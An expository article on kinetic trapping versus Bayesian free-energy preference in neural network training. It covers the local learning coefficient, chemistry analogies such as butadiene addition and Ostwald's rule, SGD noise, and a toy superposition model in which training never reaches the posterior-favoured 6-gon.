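# Kinetic trapping and thermodynamic preference in neural network training

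## What is a phase, and when does Bayesian learning prefer one to another?

Thermodynamic preference ranks the solutions of a learning problem by free energy, a number that combines how well a solution fits the data with how many nearby settings of the network fit about as well. This ranking does not depend on how hard each solution is to find. Kinetic trapping occurs when training settles on one solution because a higher-ranked one would take too long to reach. The terms come from chemistry, where the product that forms fastest is often not the most stable one. In machine learning, the ranking comes from Bayesian statistics, and the training algorithm determines which solution the network reaches.

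The gap between the two matters because a good fit to the data does not show which solution a network has found. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that large networks can reach zero error on a training set whose labels are random, and that two networks with equally low error can behave differently on inputs unlike any in the training set.

### Training and Bayesian updating

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write w for the list of weights and d for its length. The loss L_n(w) measures how badly the network with weights w does on n training examples. It is the average, over those examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses, both fit this description. L(w) is the same average over an unlimited supply of new examples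 from the same source.

Gradient descent starts from random weights, repeatedly makes the small change that lowers L_n fastest, and ends with a single w. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates each change from a small random batch of examples, which makes its path noisy.

Bayesian learning ends with a probability distribution over every possible w. It begins with a prior φ(w), a distribution that encodes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The probability that weights w give to the whole data set is e^(−nL_n(w)). Multiply the prior by that factor, divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one, and the result is the posterior. The total has a name of its own, the marginal likelihood:

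Z_n = ∫ e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

This is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, so it measures how well the model, including its prior, predicted the data before any fitting. Nobody can compute the integral directly for a large network, but it still serves as a standard because it determines how strongly the data and the prior together support each solution, regardless of the training algorithm.

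### Phases and their free energy

A network can often solve one problem in several distinct ways, and the posterior spreads over all of them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) divides the space of weights into regions called phases, each containing an interior point w* that minimizes the loss in that region. This definition doesn't fully determine the boundaries. A useful phase groups weights around one kind of solution, and Chen and colleagues confirmed by sampling that the posterior inside the regions that mattered was concentrated near the chosen w*.

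Restrict the integral for Z_n to a single phase W, take minus the logarithm, and the result is the local free energy:

F(W) = −log ∫_W e^(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The regions together make up the whole space, so their integrals add up to Z_n, and the share of the posterior in phase W is e^(−F(W)) divided by the sum of e^(−F) over all phases. Small gaps in F therefore make large differences in share: a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, and a gap of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the contributions of every phase except the one with the lowest free energy as exponentially suppressed. The phase with the lowest local free energy is the Bayes-favoured phase, and "Bayesian learning prefers phase A to phase B" means that A holds more of the posterior than B.

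### The local learning coefficient

Two things set the size of F(W): how low the loss goes inside the phase, and how much room there is near the bottom. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through a volume. Take all the weights near w* whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

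V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number whose factor disappears when m = 1.

For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, x₁² + … + x_d², the weights with loss below ε form a ball of radius √ε. Its volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. For the flatter bowl x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴, the width of the near-optimal region in each direction scales as ε^(1/4), so λ = d/4. The loss x²y² in the plane is zero along both axes, and its near-optimal weights fill a cross-shaped region of area about √ε · log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A quadratic bowl in the plane has λ = 1.

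A lower λ means that near-optimal weights are more plentiful, so specifying a good setting takes less information. Halving an already small tolerance requires about λ extra bits. A phase with low λ is simple in this sense. Neural networks have λ below d/2 because of their structure. For instance, if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can change freely without affecting the output, and every such free direction adds volume. Statisticians call models of this kind singular.

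The LLC differs from the older idea that good minima are flat. Flatness measures usually rely on the curvature of the loss, which a smooth change of coordinates can alter without changing the network's behaviour. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under such changes. The usual formula for the free energy of a bowl-shaped minimum also contains the log determinant of the Hessian, which is undefined if any direction is perfectly flat.

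"Simple" here always means simple for a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model, w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity is simpler by any ordinary standard, but the weights that produce it have λ = 1/2, while those that produce the lookup table have λ = 1/16, because w⁸ is extremely flat near w = 0. They consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly, but that is a conjecture.

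The step from volume to free energy is short. Inside a phase, the factor e^(−n(L(w) − L(w*))) stays close to 1 while the excess loss is below about 1/n, and dies away quickly above that. The integral therefore comes to roughly e^(−nL_n(w*)) times the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1) up to a constant. Taking minus the logarithm gives

F(W) ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + c

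The first term is the misfit, which grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. The second is the complexity penalty, which grows only with log n. The third is usually negligible. The last, c, contains everything that does not grow with n, including the prior's density at the solution. For a bowl-shaped minimum, the complexity penalty is (d/2)·log n, or (1/2)·log n per weight, which is the textbook penalty for extra parameters.

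The statistician Sumio Watanabe proved the expansion for singular models as a whole, and Lau and colleagues extend it to the neighbourhood of one solution. For the proof to work, the loss must be analytic (a strong form of smoothness), all the best weights in the phase must make the same predictions, and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio must stay in proportion to its mean. The last two conditions hold automatically when some setting of the network exactly reproduces the true source of the data. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable they are for real data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, prove a counterpart for agents that learn from rewards, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of the loss.

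### Where one phase overtakes another

Take a simple phase A that fits poorly and a complex phase B that fits better. Write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the value in B minus the value in A, so that ΔL is negative and Δλ positive. Leaving out the log log term,

F(B) − F(A) ≈ n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc

B's advantage in fit grows linearly with n, and its handicap in complexity grows logarithmically. With few examples the handicap is the larger of the two and the posterior sits mostly in A. With enough examples the linear term must overtake the logarithm, and the posterior moves to B. Chen and colleagues locate the crossing by setting the difference to zero. If the constants are equal, the condition is

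n / log n = Δλ / |ΔL|

and the n that satisfies it is the critical sample size. The change in which phase holds most of the posterior, as n passes that value, is a Bayesian phase transition. (The equation also has a root close to n = 1, where the expansion means nothing.)

Suppose B has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 1. The two phases are equally probable when n / log n = 100, which is at about 650 examples. At n = 100, B's free energy minus A's is −1 + 4.6 = 3.6, so the posterior favors A by about 37 to 1. At n = 1,000 the difference is −10 + 6.9 = −3.1, and the posterior favors B by about 22 to 1. At n = 5,000, A's share of the posterior is about one part in 10¹⁸.

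In this example, the posterior odds shift gradually, from 10 to 1 for A at roughly n = 360 to 10 to 1 for B at about n = 910. The literature often describes this shift as a jump at the critical sample size, which is an exaggeration here. If the gaps in fit and complexity were both ten times larger, the crossing would stay where it is, since it depends only on their ratio, but the same change in odds would happen between about 620 and 675 examples. The transition is therefore sharp only when the phases differ greatly in both fit and complexity.

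The predicted crossing is only approximate. The constants matter at moderate n. For one pair of phases in a very small network, Chen and colleagues computed a crossing at about 380 examples with the constants included and 327 without them. The formula also uses the population loss L for both phases, but the measured gap in loss fluctuates around its mean from one data set to another, so the crossing shifts too. The expansion describes large n, while a crossing may happen at modest n, and Chen and colleagues treat the formula's accuracy there as an empirical question. If B has the lower loss, the lower λ and the lower constant, it is ahead at every sample size and there is no crossing.

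When two phases have the same loss, the terms linear in n cancel, and the phase with the smaller λ is preferred at large n. The odds in its favour grow as n^|Δλ|, so with a difference of 1 and a thousand examples they are about a thousand to one, before constants. A gap in loss has a much stronger effect because it enters the odds exponentially. Even a gap of 0.01 changes the free energy by ten units at n = 1,000, so the losses must be almost exactly equal for λ to determine the preference. If the constants favour the phase with the larger λ, that phase can still be preferred at small n, until |Δλ|·log n exceeds the gap in the constants. A Bayesian phase transition can therefore go from high complexity to low as well as from low to high. If λ is also equal, the phase with the larger multiplicity m is preferred, and if m is equal too, the constants determine the preference.

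*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses this rule to compare networks that have memorised their training examples with networks that have learned the underlying pattern, both at a training loss near zero. In Watanabe's theory, the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on fresh data is about λ/n, so among phases that all match the true source, the one with the most posterior mass also predicts best. However, Levine points out that the theory does not show that a solution with small λ behaves as intended on inputs from outside the training distribution.

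### Sample size, temperature and training time

Sample size is only one of the quantities that can change which solution a network represents. These quantities are easy to confuse because people use "phase transition" for a change caused by any of them.

Temperature changes how much the data count. The tempered posterior replaces e^(−nL_n(w)) with e^(−βnL_n(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. It equals the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1, and it concentrates on the best-fitting weights as β goes to infinity. With β included, the volume argument gives a free energy of about βn·L_n(w*) + λ·log(βn), so to leading order β and n matter only through their product. Halving β therefore doubles the number of examples needed for a crossing, and a high temperature favours simple phases for the same reason that a small data set does.

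Weight decay, a common form of regularisation that penalises the squared size of the weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. A prior with variance σ² adds ‖w*‖²/2σ² to a solution's constant term c, so a stronger penalty makes phases that need large weights less preferred. If the penalty grows in proportion to n, it acts like a change in the loss and affects the linear term.

Training time is the number of steps SGD has taken. The data, loss function and prior stay fixed as it increases, so every local free energy does too. When the loss drops abruptly in the middle of training, one set of weights has moved from one region to another. Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition to distinguish it from a Bayesian transition, in which no weights move and the distribution over them changes because the sample size n has changed. They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition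 between the same two phases underlies each dynamical transition, which would make training time a rough proxy for sample size. Elliott and colleagues call the link to SGD conjectural, and Cullen and colleagues decline to equate training time with sample size.

The free energy expansion has no term for how long an optimiser takes to move between phases. If a ridge of high loss separates two phases, making the ridge ten times higher does not noticeably change the local free energy of either phase. Each local free energy is an integral over the weights in one phase, and the weights on the ridge already had almost no posterior mass. The posterior therefore stays essentially the same, but an optimiser that has to cross the ridge may take vastly longer or never cross it.

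Levine describes an idealised optimiser whose long-run distribution is exactly the posterior. It is a diffusion that moves downhill on n·L_n(w) − log φ(w) while Gaussian noise of fixed strength perturbs it, and researchers use a discrete version of it as the sampler for estimating the LLC. The result holds in the limit of infinite time and gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. Ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from its choice of batches, has no such guarantee even in that limit. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to rank solutions and attribute the timing of any move between them to the dynamics of optimisation. Chen and colleagues see no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions in training. The posterior can move from one phase to another while training never does, if the phases are far apart or separated by high loss barriers.

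## What do kinetic and thermodynamic control mean in chemistry, and what carries over to training?

A chemical system can also end up in a state other than the most stable one, and in some reactions chemists can switch the same mixture between the two. The standard example is the addition of hydrogen bromide (HBr) to 1,3-butadiene, a chain of four carbon atoms with a double bond at each end.

### One reaction, two products

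The hydrogen attaches to a carbon at the end of the chain, which leaves a positive charge spread over the second and fourth carbons. Bromide can attach to the second carbon, giving the 1,2 adduct, or to the fourth, giving the 1,4 adduct. NC State's *Kinetic versus Thermodynamic Control of Reactions* gives the ratio of 1,2 to 1,4 adduct as 71:29 at 0 °C and 15:85 at 40 °C. If a chemist warms the cold mixture to 40 °C with HBr present, the ratio drifts to 15:85, the same ratio that the reaction reaches when run at 40 °C from the start.

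The 1,2 adduct forms faster because positive charge is more stable on the second carbon, which lowers the transition state (the highest-energy arrangement on the way to the product). The 1,4 adduct is more stable because its double bond has a carbon neighbour on both sides instead of one. At 0 °C the products rarely break apart, so their ratio reflects how fast each one forms, which chemists call kinetic control. At 40 °C, as Master Organic Chemistry's *Reactions of Dienes* explains, both adducts can lose their bromide and return to the charged intermediate. Under this thermodynamic control, each molecule reacts many times and the 1,4 adduct accumulates because it loses its bromide less readily.

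Under kinetic control, the natural logarithm of the product ratio is the difference between the two barriers divided by RT, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. Under thermodynamic control, it is the difference in free energy between the products divided by RT. The ratios above imply that the barrier to the 1,2 adduct is only about 0.5 kcal/mol lower and the free energy of the 1,4 adduct only about 1.1 kcal/mol lower.

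Published ratios differ somewhat, but the reversal appears in all of them. LibreTexts' *Kinetic versus Thermodynamic Control* gives 60:40 at 0 °C, and Master Organic Chemistry gives 45:55 at room temperature. A partly equilibrated reaction should give intermediate ratios, so the label "kinetic" or "thermodynamic" always refers to a particular temperature and reaction time.

Warming the flask helps the more stable product only because it lets the other product revert. At equilibrium, a higher temperature makes the mixture more even. With a fixed energy gap of 1.1 kcal/mol, the share of the 1,4 adduct would fall from 85% at 40 °C to 81% at 100 °C.

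### How long a barrier holds

The time a system takes to cross a barrier at a fixed temperature follows a law that Arrhenius justified physically and that Eyring and Kramers refined. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews it for a particle that moves downhill on a landscape V while random noise of strength ε, the temperature, pushes it about. The mean time to get from one minimum to another is

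τ ≈ C · e^(ΔV/ε)

where ΔV is the height of the lowest pass above the starting minimum. In one dimension C is 2π divided by the square root of the product of two curvatures, one at the minimum and one (in absolute value) at the pass.

For a barrier of height 1 with both curvatures equal to 1, the mean wait for a crossing is about 930 time units at ε = 0.2, 138,000 at ε = 0.1, and 3 billion at ε = 0.05. Each halving of the temperature squares the exponential factor, so a modest reduction in noise can turn a routine crossing into one that is too rare to observe in practice.

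The formula does not include the depth of the destination, so a much deeper minimum on the far side doesn't shorten the wait, although it does lengthen the wait for a return. The waiting time is random and exponentially distributed, so about 37% of particles are still in place after the mean time has passed. In several dimensions, the wait also depends on the shape of the landscape, and a broad pass shortens it. The formula for this case has the determinant of the curvature matrix at the starting minimum in its denominator. That determinant is zero when some directions are perfectly flat, so the standard prefactor does not apply to the degenerate minima of neural networks.

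Such a particle has a long-run distribution proportional to e^(−V/ε). It also obeys detailed balance, meaning that at equilibrium it moves from any place x to any place y as often as from y to x.

### Ostwald's rule of stages

When a substance can crystallise in several forms, the least stable form often appears first and more stable forms replace it in turn. Wilhelm Ostwald proposed this as a rule in 1897. The usual explanation relies on nucleation, the formation of the first small piece of the new phase. A spherical nucleus of radius r gains free energy in proportion to its volume and pays for its surface:

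ΔG(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

Here γ is the surface energy per unit area and g the free energy gained per unit volume. Small nuclei cost more than they gain and tend to dissolve. The cost peaks at r = 2γ/g, where it equals

ΔG* = 16πγ³ / (3g²)

The nucleation rate is proportional to e^(−ΔG*/kT), where ΔG* is the barrier and k is the Boltzmann constant. A less stable form has a smaller g, which raises its barrier, but it usually resembles the liquid or solution more closely and so has a smaller γ, which lowers the barrier in proportion to γ³. If g and γ are both 30% smaller, the barrier is also 30% smaller. If the stable form's barrier is 50 kT, the metastable form's is then 35 kT, and the metastable form nucleates about three million times as fast, other things being equal. Close to the metastable form's own melting point or solubility limit, though, its g approaches zero and its barrier grows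 without limit, so the stable form nucleates first.

This argument depends on a correlation between stability and surface energy that has exceptions. Hedges and Whitelam (2011), in *Limit of validity of Ostwald's rule of stages*, say that Ostwald's rule has no theoretical foundation and list cases that break it, including amino acid crystallisation and the simulated freezing of carbon dioxide. It is more defensible to say that the phase with the lowest barrier nucleates, whether or not it is the stable one, and *Homogeneous nucleation near a second phase transition and Ostwald's step rule* supports this with numerical calculations. A transition with several intermediate phases can also skip some of them. *Nucleation of a stable solid from melt* (2013) warns that failing to see a metastable phase during the transition does not show that none exists.

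A rod one molecule wide has no such barrier, because its boundary is two ends whose energy stays the same as the rod grows. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Ostwald's Rule of Stages in one-dimension*, tested the rule in a similar system, a short peptide that assembles row by row on graphite. With an atomic force microscope, they saw a metastable phase appear within 6 minutes at 4 micromolar, and the stable phase after about 31 minutes. The metastable islands then dissolved as the stable ones grew. At 1 micromolar, only the stable phase appeared.

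They explain the order by rates alone. Each phase forms rows at a rate K(c − c_e), where c is the concentration and c_e is the concentration below which the phase dissolves. K contains e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the activation energy for building the first pair of molecules. The stable phase has the lower c_e, and so the larger driving force c − c_e, but the smaller K. At high concentration the difference in driving force hardly matters, so the metastable phase forms faster because of its larger K. Below a crossover, which they place between 1 and 4 micromolar, the stable phase forms faster.

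Chen, Xia and colleagues inferred the larger activation energy of the stable phase from the order in which the phases appeared and did not measure it separately. Faster imaging also caught rows of the stable phase only 2 minutes after injection, so the finding is about which phase forms in quantity early on, not which forms the first row. The experiment still shows that a less stable phase can dominate early without a thermodynamic nucleation barrier, although an activation barrier remained.

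### Supercooling, hysteresis and glass

Nucleation also explains why a liquid can stay liquid below its freezing point. Small droplets of very pure water remain liquid down to nearly −40 °C because no nucleus large enough to grow has formed. The liquid is metastable, which means it is stable against small disturbances even though ice has a lower free energy.

A one-dimensional landscape shows how a system can stay in a state that is no longer preferred. When h is near 0, V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx has one valley near x = −1 and another near x = +1. Changing h tilts the landscape. The right valley is lower when h is positive, so the equilibrium preference changes sides at h = 0. Without noise, a ball in the left valley stays there as h rises until h reaches about 0.385, where the left valley disappears and the ball rolls right. If h then falls, the ball stays on the right until h reaches about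 −0.385. Between those values the ball's position depends on its history, which physicists call hysteresis. The value at which a valley disappears is called the spinodal. Noise makes the ball leave earlier, because the barrier it must cross shrinks as h approaches the spinodal. At h = 0.2, the barrier out of the left valley is about a third of its height at h = 0.

A liquid that cools fast enough becomes a glass instead of a crystal, because its molecules slow down until they can no longer rearrange within the time of the experiment. A supercooled liquid has reached equilibrium within the liquid phase, but a glass has not, and the glass's properties depend on how fast it cooled. A network could likewise miss the Bayes-favoured phase by settling in another phase or by never settling within any.

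### From the flask to the network

The table sets out the correspondence and how far it holds.

| In chemistry | In training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of a product | Local free energy of a phase | Well for the posterior, poorly for SGD |
| Barrier | Rise in loss on the easiest path between phases | Well where the loss does rise; many stalls involve no rise |
| Temperature | Learning rate divided by batch size | Loosely, as SGD noise varies with place and direction |
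| Time | Number of steps times learning rate | Well, except that the learning rate also changes the noise |
| Nucleation | Part of the network adopts a new solution first | Weakly, as weights have no surface |
| Product ratio | Share of random starts that end in each phase | Well, given many runs |

The free-energy comparison holds almost exactly for the posterior. With a flat prior, the posterior is the distribution over weights that minimises U − S/n, where U is the average training loss, S is the distribution's entropy (spread), and n is the number of examples. This has the form of the free energy in physics, U − TS, with a temperature T of 1/n. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues propose in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) that SGD with a fixed learning rate also minimises U − TS, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

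They tested this on small image-recognition networks, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed so that the learning rate had a constant meaning. For each learning rate, they measured the loss and estimated the entropy after training had levelled off, then looked for a temperature at which the observed values minimised the free energy. In a network too small to fit all its training images, such a temperature existed over a broad range of learning rates and rose steadily with the learning rate. In a larger network that could fit them all, one also existed at moderate learning rates, but at low ones the temperature fell towards zero and training converged on an optimum. The entropy was estimated from windows of 1,000 samples along a single run, so it describes the spread of weights near where the run settled and cannot be used to tell whether the run had found the phase with the lowest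 free energy.

In a flask, one temperature controls both the preference between products and the speed of reaching equilibrium, but training has two temperatures. The Bayesian ranking of phases depends on a temperature equal to one over the number of examples, or 1/50,000 for a data set of 50,000 images. The speed of movement between phases depends on the temperature of the SGD noise, which an engineer sets separately. Even if a run reached equilibrium, it would generally do so at SGD's temperature, where the preferred phase may differ from the Bayes-favoured one.

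SGD's temperature is also not a single number. Most work takes it to be proportional to learning rate over batch size, while *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) makes it a function of learning rate and weight decay. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a formula for the noise near a minimum when the loss is squared error. Under several approximations, its covariance is

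Σ(w) ≈ (2L_n(w)/B) · H

where B is the batch size and H the matrix of curvatures at the minimum. The noise is therefore stronger where the loss is higher and absent along flat directions. This changes the escape law itself, so that the ratio of losses matters and not their difference.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, found that SGD's noise is uneven across directions. In three networks, the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. They also prove, assuming a steady state exists, that SGD's long-run distribution follows the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise it follows a different function, which has its minima in different places.

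The sources disagree about whether the noise depends on position. Chaudhari and Soatto found almost the same noise spectrum at 20%, 40% and 100% of training and treated the noise as constant. Mori and colleagues found in experiments that the noise scales with the loss, and *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a term in general. In theory, the noise disappears when a network fits every example exactly, because every example's gradient is then zero and batches no longer differ. The posterior still ranks these solutions by their local learning coefficients, but SGD cannot move between them without weight decay or some other source of movement. Kinetic control is therefore strongest in the large networks where the Bayesian preference for simplicity applies to the most solutions.

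SGD need not obey detailed balance either. Chaudhari and Soatto argue that uneven noise adds a circulating force, so that the most likely paths are loops. To look for these loops, they trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data, and found slow periodic components in the path of the weights and correlations that persisted over very long times. Slow diffusion along a flat valley could also produce long correlations, so the periodic components are the stronger evidence. Without detailed balance, the relative probability of two phases can no longer be found by comparing their free energies. A version of the barrier law still holds, but the height of the pass in the exponent is replaced by what Berglund describes as the quasipotential, which measures how hard the noise must push against the prevailing drift along the easiest path.

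In the continuous approximation of SGD, each step advances time by the learning rate, and the noise strength, which acts as the temperature, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Raising the learning rate therefore increases both the time covered per step and the temperature. An experimenter who wants to change only the temperature should change the batch size.

Training over time also differs from cooling. A chemist supercools a liquid by lowering its temperature while it stays liquid. The Bayesian equivalent would be to add data, since the number of examples n and the inverse temperature enter the posterior as a product. An ordinary training run uses a fixed data set, so it resembles a quench, in which a hot, disordered sample goes straight into its final conditions. A hysteresis experiment would need to add examples and then remove them, carrying the weights over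 throughout.

Nucleation carries over least well. A crystal nucleus converts its neighbours because they touch it, and its barrier comes from its surface, but weights have no such geometry. A few hidden units might acquire a useful feature and make it easier for others to follow, and some researchers have proposed a nucleation rate law for language models on similar grounds, but γ and g have no agreed counterparts in training.

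The barrier line also fails because many stalls in training happen at saddles, points where the slope is zero but some direction leads downhill. Consider a network with two weights, u and v, whose output should equal 1 and whose loss is ½(1 − uv)². At u = v = 0 the slope is zero, but the loss falls if both weights grow together. Gradient descent without noise takes about 7 time units to leave if it starts at u = v = 0.001, and about 14 if it starts a thousand times closer to zero. In the Kramers example, by contrast, halving the temperature multiplied the wait by 22,000. A network near a saddle is slow but not metastable, because it will leave without help from noise.

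### Do networks follow Ostwald's rule?

Networks often fit simple patterns before complicated ones. This resembles Ostwald's rule, in which a less stable form appears first and a more stable one later. Whether the rule applies depends on what the intermediate solution is.

With two independent patterns, the loss in the example becomes ½(1 − u₁v₁)² + ½(0.1 − u₂v₂)². From the same start of 0.001, the strong pattern takes about 7 time units to reach half its final strength and the weak one takes about 58. For most of that time the network represents only the strong pattern, and the loss stays on a plateau at 0.005. The strong pattern comes first only because its descent is steeper. Even the peptide rows had an activation barrier to cross, but this plateau is a saddle with no barrier around it, so the intermediate is not a metastable phase. The process resembles Ostwald's rule only in the order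 of events.

The posterior can also shift from simple to complex solutions as the number of examples grows, but this isn't Ostwald's rule either, because each solution is the preferred one at the sample sizes where it appears. A counterpart in training would need an intermediate solution that is locally stable at a sample size where the posterior already favours its successor. It would also need a reason why solutions near the starting point are generally easier to reach and less favoured. Surface energy provides that reason for crystals. Small initial weights might provide it for networks, since a network that starts near zero output is already close to simple functions. However, the link between stability and ease of formation in crystals is a tendency with known exceptions, and nobody has established how general it is in networks.

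## Has training been seen to miss a phase that the posterior enters?

Yes, this has been seen in one very small network. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with 18 weights at a range of sample sizes, and also trained it with SGD. As the sample size grew from 600 to 700, most of the posterior moved from one solution to another. SGD reached the first solution in several runs, but no run went on to the second, even with 1,000 training examples. The reason is not yet known.

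### A network that draws polygons

The network is a toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. Superposition means that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions to hold them. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, six input numbers pass through two hidden numbers, and the network tries to reproduce all six at its output:

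f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input has one non-zero entry, with a random position and a random value between 0 and 1.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. If feature i has the value μ, output j is ReLU(μ·(W_i·W_j) + b_j). Two arrows that point in similar directions interfere, because feature i also produces some output at j. Arrows at least 90° apart don't interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative and ReLU removes it. A negative bias suppresses interference between nearby arrows but distorts each feature's own output.

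The good solutions are regular polygons. Four arrows at right angles reproduce four features perfectly and leave out the other two, for a mean squared error of 2/18, or about 0.111. A 5-gon uses five arrows of length 1.17 with biases of −0.28 and leaves out one feature. A 6-gon uses all six arrows, with length 1.32 and biases of −0.62, and reproduces every feature imperfectly. Chen and colleagues proved that these shapes are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, and catalogued 18 families of them. Some families, marked with a plus sign as in 5⁺-gon, have a small positive bias for a left-out feature, so the network outputs a constant value for it. In other variants of the 4-gon, large negative biases switch off some of the corners.

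| Solution | Loss | LLC | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | at least 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

For these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. Rotating the 6-gon doesn't change the loss, so 17 of its 18 directions count, which gives an LLC of 8.5. The 5-gon has three more free directions, because the ignored feature's arrow and bias can vary without affecting the output. That leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

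### Where the posterior changes sides

The 6-gon has a loss 0.02055 lower and an LLC 1.5 higher than the other phase. If we ignore constant terms, the two phases are equally probable when n / log n = 1.5 / 0.02055 ≈ 73, which gives n ≈ 445 examples.

Chen and colleagues give 601 instead, because they include the constant that comes from the prior. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so their Gaussian prior, with variance 1, charges it 2.75 more. The crossing then solves

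0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75

The transition is gradual. By the same formula, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the 5-gon at about 470 examples and 10 to 1 in favor of the 6-gon at about 730.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by sampling from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which in the long run visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior mass. At each sample size they generated ten data sets and ran six chains on each. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the shape that the arrows form and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 601. Below about 400 examples the samples were too spread out to sort reliably, and they warn against reading much into the match with the prediction in that range.

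The close match at 601 is less impressive than it looks, because a factor of one half is missing from the calculation. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to e^(−½·squared error), and they describe the sampler as using that definition. The loss that enters the free energy should then be half the squared error. The values in the table are the whole squared error, as the 4-gon's 2/18 confirms, and the calculation of 601 uses them unhalved. With the half included, the crossing moves to about 1,010 examples without constants and 1,317 with them. (If the logarithm also uses n/2, the figures are exactly double the originals, at 890 and 1,202.)

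There are two ways to reconcile this with the sampled transition. The sampler may have used the likelihood without the half, in which case 601 is the right number to compare. Otherwise, the agreement depends on a second omission that offsets the missing half. The constant of 2.75 covers only the prior's density at each solution and leaves out the constants in the volume of near-optimal weights around it. In the standard Gaussian approximation, each constrained direction contributes a factor of √(2π) to that volume, and the 6-gon has three more such directions. These factors alone favour the 6-gon by 2.76, which cancels the prior's penalty. The calculation also omits a term from the curvature of the loss. With the half included, a crossing at 650 would need the constants to favour the 6-gon by about 3 in total, and the omitted terms could be that large.

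Either way, sampling shows that the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at a moderate sample size, and this result doesn't depend on the free energy formula. It is weaker evidence that the formula can locate such a move to within a hundred examples.

### What SGD did

In the first set of training runs, Chen and colleagues started SGD at a 4-gon with a little random noise added. They chose this start so that runs would pass through high-loss solutions early, which makes transitions easier to see. Each run used 1,000 examples in batches of 20, with a learning rate of 0.005, for 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps. Of the runs from 30 random seeds, they plot the seven that made any transition. Three went from a 4⁺-gon to a 5-gon, four moved between different kinds of 4-gon, and none reached the 6-gon.

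The 400 runs in the second set started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, where simple solutions have more of the probability. These runs also trained on 1,000 examples, for 5,000 passes. Their losses levelled off at those of the known critical points, and the solutions with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

Across both sets, the transitions they observed were several moves among 4-gons, the move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, and the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. At each one, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. They never observed the move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

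The LLC estimates can also be unreliable at high-loss solutions. The estimator samples near the current weights, and at these solutions the sampler sometimes moved into a lower-loss phase, which produced impossible negative values. Chen and colleagues corrected this for the catalogued critical points by adjusting the step size and discarding runs that escaped. They did not correct it along the training trajectories, where they rely on the order of the estimates and not on their size.

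### Is the 5-gon a trap?

At 1,000 examples, the sampled posterior was mostly in the 6-gon. A run that settled in the 5-gon with that much data therefore ended up outside the Bayes-favoured phase, as a kinetically trapped run would.

However, these runs don't show why training didn't move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues did not measure the loss along any path between the two, so the obstacle could be a high ridge in the loss, an exit that is rarely found, or slow movement. They also note that the transition may have a low probability per step, in which case finite runs could miss it. In the first set, only three of the 30 seeds reached the 5-gon, where such a transition would start. The runs were deliberately started near a 4-gon, so they also don't show how often training from ordinary random weights would end in the 6-gon.

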